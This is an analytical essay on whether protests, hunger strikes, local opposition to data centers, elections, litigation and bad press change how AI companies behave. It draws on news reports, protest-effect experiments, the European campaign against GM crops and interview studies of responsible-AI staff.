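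In 2025 Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for 30 days, living on vitamins and electrolytes. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a shorter fast outside DeepMind in London. Morgan reports that neither company responded.

Turnout has risen and fallen since then. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, reported dozens of people in March. In July, hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter (2026), in *Photos*. But only about two dozen came to a September rally outside Dreamforce, a large technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). The October protest drew a similarly small crowd at OpenAI, but KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) notes that activists also rallied in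 other cities and on campuses. If all 50 places drew two dozen people each, the total was about 1,200.

In August, students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office, carrying signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator". Police arrested 13 of them after two hours, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The climate group Sunrise Movement organized the protest with QuitGPT, which also ran the ChatGPT boycott.

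Elliot Callender, who is 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November, four days after AI researchers and local residents protested there on the day of its stock market listing (Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Callender listed eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*, describes several of the demands on Anthropic:

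- stop work on recursive self-improvement
- stop training and developing AI
- spend at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty
- add a message to all its products headed "AI might kill everyone"

Anthropic did not immediately respond to Davis's request for comment. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Ferreira (2026) reports that Callender argued a strike of more than 40 days would be bad press for the company. The strike was still going on 2 December, its tenth day.

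### Promises that depend on rivals

The protesters' clearest gains are public statements by AI company executives. Stop The AI Race says a conditional pause was the main demand of the 2025 protest at DeepMind. In January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would be open to such a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there that he would "figure something out" if the race were only between him and Hassabis.

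The Anthropic Institute, part of the company, later put a similar position in writing. In a passage Sloan quotes, it says it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It also promises research into how developers could check on one another.

The protests may have prompted some of this, but the evidence is weak. Hassabis spoke four months after a hunger strike that DeepMind had ignored, and the heads of all three leading companies had already publicly acknowledged a risk of extinction in 2023. The theory also predicts such statements without any protest, because a company doesn't have to act on a conditional offer while its rivals refuse. The promised research matters more, because it could make the condition easier to meet.

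According to Stop The AI Race, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause, regardless of what its rivals did, if its own AI became too dangerous.

The protests are a poor test of whether companies refuse because stopping would cost too much. A Saturday march by a few hundred people costs an AI company almost nothing, so it might have refused a much cheaper demand too. Callender's list is a slightly better test because some of its conditions would cost much more to meet than others. Anthropic had already warned investors about existential risk, so it could add a warning to its products without admitting anything new, though a message that AI might kill everyone would probably put off some customers. By the tenth day of the hunger strike, Anthropic had not met even that condition. This suggests that even a moderate demand can fail when a protest causes too little disruption, but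 one short hunger strike is very little evidence.

### The dispute over civil disobedience

If companies can ignore lawful marches, protesters could try more disruptive tactics. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures.

Supporters of hunger strikes argue that people in an emergency should act like they are in one. They also think Anthropic is a sensible target, because many of its employees worry about the same risks and might raise them with managers after walking past a striker. Opponents reply that a hunger strike cannot force a company to give up its main business, and that most of the attention comes from people who already agree. They also don't want the movement to encourage its members to risk their lives for an untested strategy. Blocking doors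 could also alienate safety researchers inside the companies, who are allies of a kind that campaigners against oil companies rarely had.

Violence by people connected with the movement has made the dispute more bitter. In November 2025, Kirchner hit Stop AI's leader during an argument over access to the group's money, according to Morgan. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who then disappeared. A member warned police of a possible threat to AI workers, and OpenAI locked down its offices. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group over about two years. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence.

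Experiments suggest that disruptive protest can raise support for a movement's moderate groups even when it lowers support for the protesters themselves. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in 2020 that extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, reduced support for the protesters and their cause. In 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 participants, who read about moderate and radical groups in the animal rights or climate movement. When the radical group used extreme tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

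A British study by Markus Ostarek and colleagues found something similar outside the laboratory. It surveyed about 1,400 people before and after Just Stop Oil, a disruptive climate group, blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But the whole country saw the news, so the study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest.

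These studies measure public opinion, not what companies do. The effect also depends on people telling the two wings apart, which may be difficult because PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names.

### Lessons from genetically modified crops

Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops in Europe held back a profitable technology without mass demonstrations. Most Europeans paid little attention to the subject before 1996. Then the mad cow disease crisis, the first shipments of GM crops and the cloning of Dolly the sheep all happened within a year. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had anything to do with the safety of GM food, but newspapers became more hostile, and opposition rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain between 1996 and 1999.

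Several governments banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in 1998, and the other major chains followed within about a year. From 1999 the European Union approved no new GM crops for several years. Activists also destroyed test fields, which made experiments more expensive, and the number of field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

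The campaign against genetically modified (GM) foods put pressure on supermarkets, which could change ingredients at little cost, and on governments, some of which included Green parties. It did not have to persuade Monsanto, the leading GM seed company, to give up its main business. Because each country could impose its own ban, activists did not need to win everywhere at once. The campaign is a precedent for stopping a technology, but it doesn't show that activists choose the right technologies to stop, since most scientists now consider approved GM foods as safe as conventional ones.

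AI protesters have some of the advantages that European campaigners against GM food had, including a worried public and more press attention than is usual for their numbers. But hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and would notice losing them, whereas GM ingredients offered European shoppers very little. Developers have also been willing to lose money for years to build better models, so they are less sensitive than a supermarket to a fall in sales. No major government supports a pause, but a town or county can refuse a data center, much as a European country could refuse a GM crop.

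### How many data centers have opponents stopped?

Residents usually oppose data centers for local reasons, such as higher electricity bills, water use, noise and falling property values. The main counts come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI research firm 10a Labs, and from Relae, which also tracks canceled projects:

| Period | Counted by | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
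| Two years covered by the first report | Data Center Watch | Not given | $18 billion blocked, $46 billion delayed |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | At least 75 blocked or delayed | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | 45 blocked or delayed | $68 billion |
| July to September 2026 | Relae | 16 stopped | $64 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the second from its *Q1 2026* (2026) and the third from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Relae's figures come from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026); seven projects were stopped in the same months of 2025. The number of opposition groups rose from 142 in 24 states in the first report to 833 in 49 states, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion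 in US data center projects* (2026).

The rows do not form a single trend. The first and last both total $64 billion, but nearly three quarters of the first total is for delayed projects, some of which may have gone ahead, while Relae counted only projects that were stopped. The projects Relae counted were worth $4 billion each on average, compared with about $1.5 billion for those Data Center Watch counted in the previous quarter, so the two may also choose or value projects differently.

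Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it has a reason to make the opposition look important. Its figures for early 2026 nonetheless fell by almost half from one quarter to the next. The dollar amounts are planned investment rather than losses, because a developer can spend much of the money elsewhere. Counts of stopped projects are also a poor guide to the industry's overall growth without a count of those that went ahead.

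The cause of the outcome is clearer here than in most corporate campaigns, because local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five, perhaps partly because of problems with finance or power supply.

### Why a local permit gives opponents leverage

Protesters outside an AI company's San Francisco office can put pressure on it but have no vote on what it does, whereas a local council can block a data center. The developer needs permission before it can build, so delay helps the opponents. Council members also answer to the people who would live beside the data center, and a few hundred angry residents can fill a public meeting and threaten to vote them out.

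Delaying a data center is also expensive. If a $4 billion data center would earn 10 percent of its cost each year, each month of delay means about $33 million in lost earnings. That is more than three times the monthly disruption cost of $10 million in the invented example of a campaign against a company's main business. Giving up one site also costs a developer far less than giving up AI, because it can try to build in another town.

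Local opponents achieve less when developers can move a project elsewhere. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data center into the city and supply it with city water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system that would use much less water. This change addressed concerns about water use but did not help opponents who wanted less AI.

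Some places now adopt restrictions before developers apply, which leaves them fewer alternatives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that Superior, Wisconsin, imposed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring city. Independence County, Arkansas, banned new centers until 2031 although nobody had proposed one. New York's governor announced a statewide moratorium on the largest new centers.

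Companies have responded with offers to pay more of the local costs. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, to replenish more water than they use, and not to ask for local property tax breaks. These promises could be expensive, but they let the company keep building. They also address residents' most common complaints, which a conditional promise to pause AI development would not.

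### Voters and the 2026 midterm elections

Transformer argues that AI safety campaigners should stop relying on experts and join forces with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will regulate AI and that the organized groups that take part will shape the law. A broad coalition could threaten politicians with lost votes, which a small group of researchers cannot do.

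Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, objects that such a coalition might drop catastrophic risk in favor of more popular causes. A moratorium on data centers can be popular without being good safety policy. Leicht also fears that a badly run popular movement would damage the experts' credibility. But in a poll that Transformer cites, extinction already ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, so campaigners who talk only about extinction will probably remain few.

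The November 2026 midterms gave this argument some support. Voters in dozens of cities approved restrictions or bans on data centers, according to Digital Journal's *'We're not for sale'* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of their leading House members then called for a national moratorium on new data centers.

It is harder to show that AI decided who won. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that data centers consistently determine election results. After the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the same publication that urged a broader movement, concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The ballot measures concerned buildings, water and electricity rather than what companies may train inside a data center. A national moratorium could slow AI development by limiting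 computing power, but President Trump could veto it.

### Political money and subpoenas

The AI industry's political spending suggests that it is more concerned about lawmakers than about small protests. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million, according to Transformer. The industry is divided, though. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

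OpenAI has also used the courts in ways that burden its critics. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which had campaigned for a California AI safety law, said a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to his home and that OpenAI wanted private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, the campaigner who had warned against attacking partial safety policies, said the subpoena to his group, the Midas Project, made it impossible to insure the group's work.

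OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating the critics. It had some reason to ask, since Encode had filed a brief that supported part of Musk's case and another recipient, the Future of Life Institute, had previously received money from him. But Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them, and messages about a state safety law had little obvious connection to the lawsuit. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

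A small nonprofit has to spend money and staff time responding to a subpoena, even one with a legitimate purpose, and this can shorten a campaign or discourage the next one. In this case, the subpoena also drew national press coverage to the critics and to a dispute over OpenAI's restructuring that few people had been following.

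## What people inside AI companies say moves their employers

Companies rarely explain in public why they gave in to a campaign or ignored it, so researchers have interviewed employees who work on responsible AI, a broad term for efforts to make AI products fair, safe, private and explainable. These employees see how managers react to a bad headline or a new law. Most of them want their employers to spend more on this work, so they are not neutral.

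### Early accounts

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people, 21 of them in the United States, at 19 organizations in late 2019. Most described employers that acted only when outsiders pushed them. The most common reason to act was "catastrophic media attention", and legal compliance was another. Eleven of the 26 volunteered for responsible AI work on top of their official jobs. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to release.

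*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. The researchers found that companies published ethical principles but gave ethics staff little authority to enforce them. The staff had to win over product managers, who decided how much of a project's time and money went to ethics work and often resisted anything that might delay the launch dates set by senior leaders.

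Metrics were another obstacle. James (a pseudonym), an intern, had to prove that a company would lose more money by leaving a harmful product alone than by restraining it, and never saw strong enough evidence to do so. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and James had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

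The work has become more formal since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a product for fairness, and those who had were often reacting to a public incident. From 2023 on, more practitioners described regular procedures and dedicated jobs. But more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, found that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development.

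### Arguments, budgets and deadlines

For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024), Wang, Datta and Dickerson interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 about what had persuaded companies to do more on responsible AI. All 16 mentioned fear of bad press, nearly all mentioned legal compliance, and 13 mentioned customers. Good press hardly mattered, although one organization tried to live up to an ethics award it had won.

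Outside pressure seems to work largely by giving these employees something to use in internal disputes, most simply an argument. Six of Wang and colleagues' participants kept examples of other companies' public failures to show to managers, and one called this the most effective thing they had tried. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organization, found out about a problem. A scandal at one company can therefore affect others that no journalist has written about.

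Pressure can also help employees get a budget. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Possible fines have a similar effect. A participant in Wang and colleagues' study said a company has to take care of these issues because liability could cost it billions.

A law can also set a deadline, which helps ethics staff because the launch date usually puts them at a disadvantage. Some companies prepare for stricter rules before they exist, or improve voluntarily in the hope of avoiding them. One participant persuaded teams to postpone a launch by a fixed number of weeks while they worked on fairness. The teams accepted the delay more easily because they knew when it would end.

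These are mostly changes to how a company builds a product, not decisions to abandon it. One participant told Wang and colleagues, "We're not in the business of saying 'stop'". This fits the theory that companies give in when they lose little by it, so campaigners who want a company to end a contract or stop developing AI may get little help from responsible-AI staff.

Protest is almost absent from these accounts. Wang and colleagues write in a footnote that no participant brought up collective action or activism, but they report elsewhere that one mentioned boycotts and grassroots campaigns. The footnote probably refers only to activism by AI workers, since it cites a paper on that subject. Protesters may still have contributed to the press coverage that everyone mentioned.

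### How managers rank their reasons

Recent surveys cover more people, but their questions are less direct. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde (2025) surveyed members of the IAPP, a professional body for people who work on privacy and AI governance, for *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. The consultancy PwC (2025) surveyed American business leaders. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports more of that survey's results.

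| Survey | Respondents | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPP, April–June 2025 | More than 600 members in 45 countries and territories | What motivates organizations to do digital governance work? | Reputation 87%, consumer expectations 79%, technological risk 62% |
| PwC, September–October 2025 | 310 leaders at director level or above | What are the "biggest benefits" of responsible AI? (any number of answers) | Return on investment and efficiency 58%, customer experience and innovation 55%, cybersecurity and data protection 51% |
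| McKinsey, December 2025–January 2026 | About 500 organizations | Which AI risks are relevant? | Inaccuracy 74%, cybersecurity 72%, regulatory compliance 63%, reputation 37% |
| McKinsey, same survey | Same | Which rules influence decisions about responsible AI? | EU privacy law 60%, EU AI Act 43%, none 12% |

Reputation comes first in the IAPP survey but well down the list in McKinsey's, where it fell from 45 percent the year before. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the IAPP asked about motives rather than risks, and about all digital governance, including privacy and online safety. A manager who worries about the company's reputation may choose "inaccuracy" from McKinsey's list because wrong answers would damage that reputation.

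PwC asked about the benefits of responsible AI, not companies' motives for adopting it. A company that adopted it after a lawsuit could still report a better return on its investment. PwC and McKinsey also sell advice on responsible AI, so they have a reason to present it as profitable.

McKinsey's figures only weakly support its conclusion that companies now care more about business value and less about compliance. The share influenced by EU privacy law fell from 65 to 60 percent, but the share influenced by the EU AI Act rose from 41 to 43 percent, and just as many respondents as before considered regulatory compliance a relevant risk. The share that named no rule fell from 17 to 12 percent, though this may be because the survey had added two technical standards to the list.

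Law seems to matter a lot where it applies and much less elsewhere. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) asked AI practitioners why they consulted the people their systems affect. Commercial reasons came first. Only 28 percent chose legal requirements, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) compared what four chatbot developers, including Google and OpenAI, published about their work. The developers gave more attention to matters covered by law than to voluntary ones such as accountability and explainability.

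The main results of these surveys include no figures for activists, investors or employee objections, so they cannot show how those pressures compare with law or the press.

### When fear of exposure discourages testing

Bad press can also make a company more secretive. One of Wang and colleagues' participants said their company worked on responsible AI but was too afraid of criticism to talk about it or do anything the public could see. Another said companies fear even weak lawsuits, because a court can make them hand over embarrassing internal documents. The same participant said companies were unsure whether responsible AI work could itself create legal risk.

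A company can save money by not testing its AI for bias. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its hiring program is biased, and a scandal would cost it $10 million. If outsiders have a 10 percent chance of discovering any bias, the expected cost of not testing is 0.2 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $200,000. A test costs $100,000, and if it finds bias, the company has to spend $3 million on repairs, because ignoring a known problem would look much worse in court. The expected cost of testing is therefore $100,000 + 0.2 × $3 million, or $700,000.

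If outsiders would discover the bias half the time, not testing has an expected cost of $1 million, which makes testing the cheaper option. Pressure should therefore encourage testing most where outsiders can find the problem themselves, as the Gender Shades auditors did with face-analysis software. It may discourage testing where the only evidence would be in the company's own files.

It is hard to tell how common this is, because companies may fail to test or publish for other reasons. Privacy and discrimination laws sometimes stop companies from collecting the data on race or sex that they need to measure bias. One of Wang and colleagues' participants got around this by recording people's pronouns instead of their gender. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), four practitioners said they had little incentive to measure harms such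 as demeaning portrayals of a group, compared with failures of service.

Published test results are consistent with secrecy but do not prove it. Stanford HAI found that almost all frontier developers reported scores on tests of their models' abilities, but of seven leading models, only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had published scores on more than two of nine common tests of safety and responsibility. Developers also run private tests, and many questions of fairness have no agreed measure. In McKinsey's survey, only 8 percent of organizations said they had experienced an AI incident, but organizations that never look for problems would also report none.

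### How far to trust these accounts

The interview studies are small and rely on people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies are probably underrepresented. Rakova and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, who may know people with similar views. Interview studies in Deng and colleagues' review averaged 27 participants, and only nine of the 161 papers included anyone from Asia.

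Only four of Wang and colleagues' 16 participants were managers or executives, so few of them made the final decisions. Employees may know that their boss approved a budget after they shared a story about another company's scandal, but not whether the story changed the decision. Wang and colleagues also asked specifically about past successes, which leaves out the times when the same argument failed.

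Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company, whom they call Siva. Siva had never felt the need to consult the fairness team and said that ethical problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticized Siva's part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Public criticism evidently doesn't persuade every manager, even when it's about their own part of the business.

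People who want their employer to seem principled have a reason to exaggerate its concern for ethics, so it is fairly convincing that so many named bad press and fines as what moves it. However, employees who have struggled to get a budget may enjoy describing their managers as cynical. The studies reached similar findings over several years, but they share many weaknesses, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

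Most of Wang and colleagues' participants worked for banks, entertainment companies and other businesses that use AI, and they were mainly concerned with fairness, so their accounts are weak evidence about how a frontier AI company would respond to demands to slow down.

### Ethics teams after 2022

Several large companies broke up their ethics teams just as AI was attracting more public attention. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Google cut an unspecified number of responsible-AI jobs, according to Fortune (2023). In March 2023, *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that Microsoft had dismissed its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. Later that year Meta split up its Responsible AI team, according to TweakTown's *Meta dissolves its team focussing on responsible AI development*.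 In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, moved the members to other roles and made the team's leader "chief futurist", according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026).

These cuts were bound to attract criticism, which suggests that fear of bad press does not decide such matters. They fit better with what Ali and colleagues heard about product launches taking priority. Platformer, which published Schiffer and Newton's report, pointed out that Microsoft was then racing to add OpenAI's technology to its products. Some of Wang and colleagues' participants also said that responsible-AI work grows in good economic times and shrinks in bad ones. The publicity did have some effect on other companies. Seven participants said that news of such treatment had given companies a reason to set themselves apart.

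Some of a team's work can continue after the team is closed. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it still had hundreds of people working on AI ethics. It told Fortune that product teams now included people accountable for applying its principles. But a former employee said the dismissed team had helped product teams understand how to apply those principles. Employees on a product team can get involved earlier, but they may find it harder to object to a launch that their manager's success depends on.

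Elsewhere, technical, security and compliance staff have taken over much of the work. In PwC's survey, 56 percent of leaders said technology, engineering, data or AI teams now led it. In McKinsey's, information security was the most common owner of AI governance, at 21 percent, followed by risk and compliance at 19 percent and dedicated AI governance roles at 17 percent. Internal audit and ethics had main responsibility at only 5 percent. IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* found privacy departments involved at 57 percent of organizations and ethics departments at 35 percent.

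Of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue, 41 percent told McKinsey they expected to spend $25 million or more on AI ethics work, though $25 million is less than 0.1 percent of such a company's revenue. Privacy departments may have less time for their new duties, because the median privacy team in a survey by ISACA, a professional association, shrank from eight people to five in a year.

The change probably helps critics whose complaint fits an existing law, because privacy and compliance staff already know how to turn a legal risk into a budget request. It does less for critics of military contracts or job losses. Even in 2023, a participant in Wang and colleagues' study said that privacy and bias testing got plenty of support, while accountability and effects on workers were "a little murkier".
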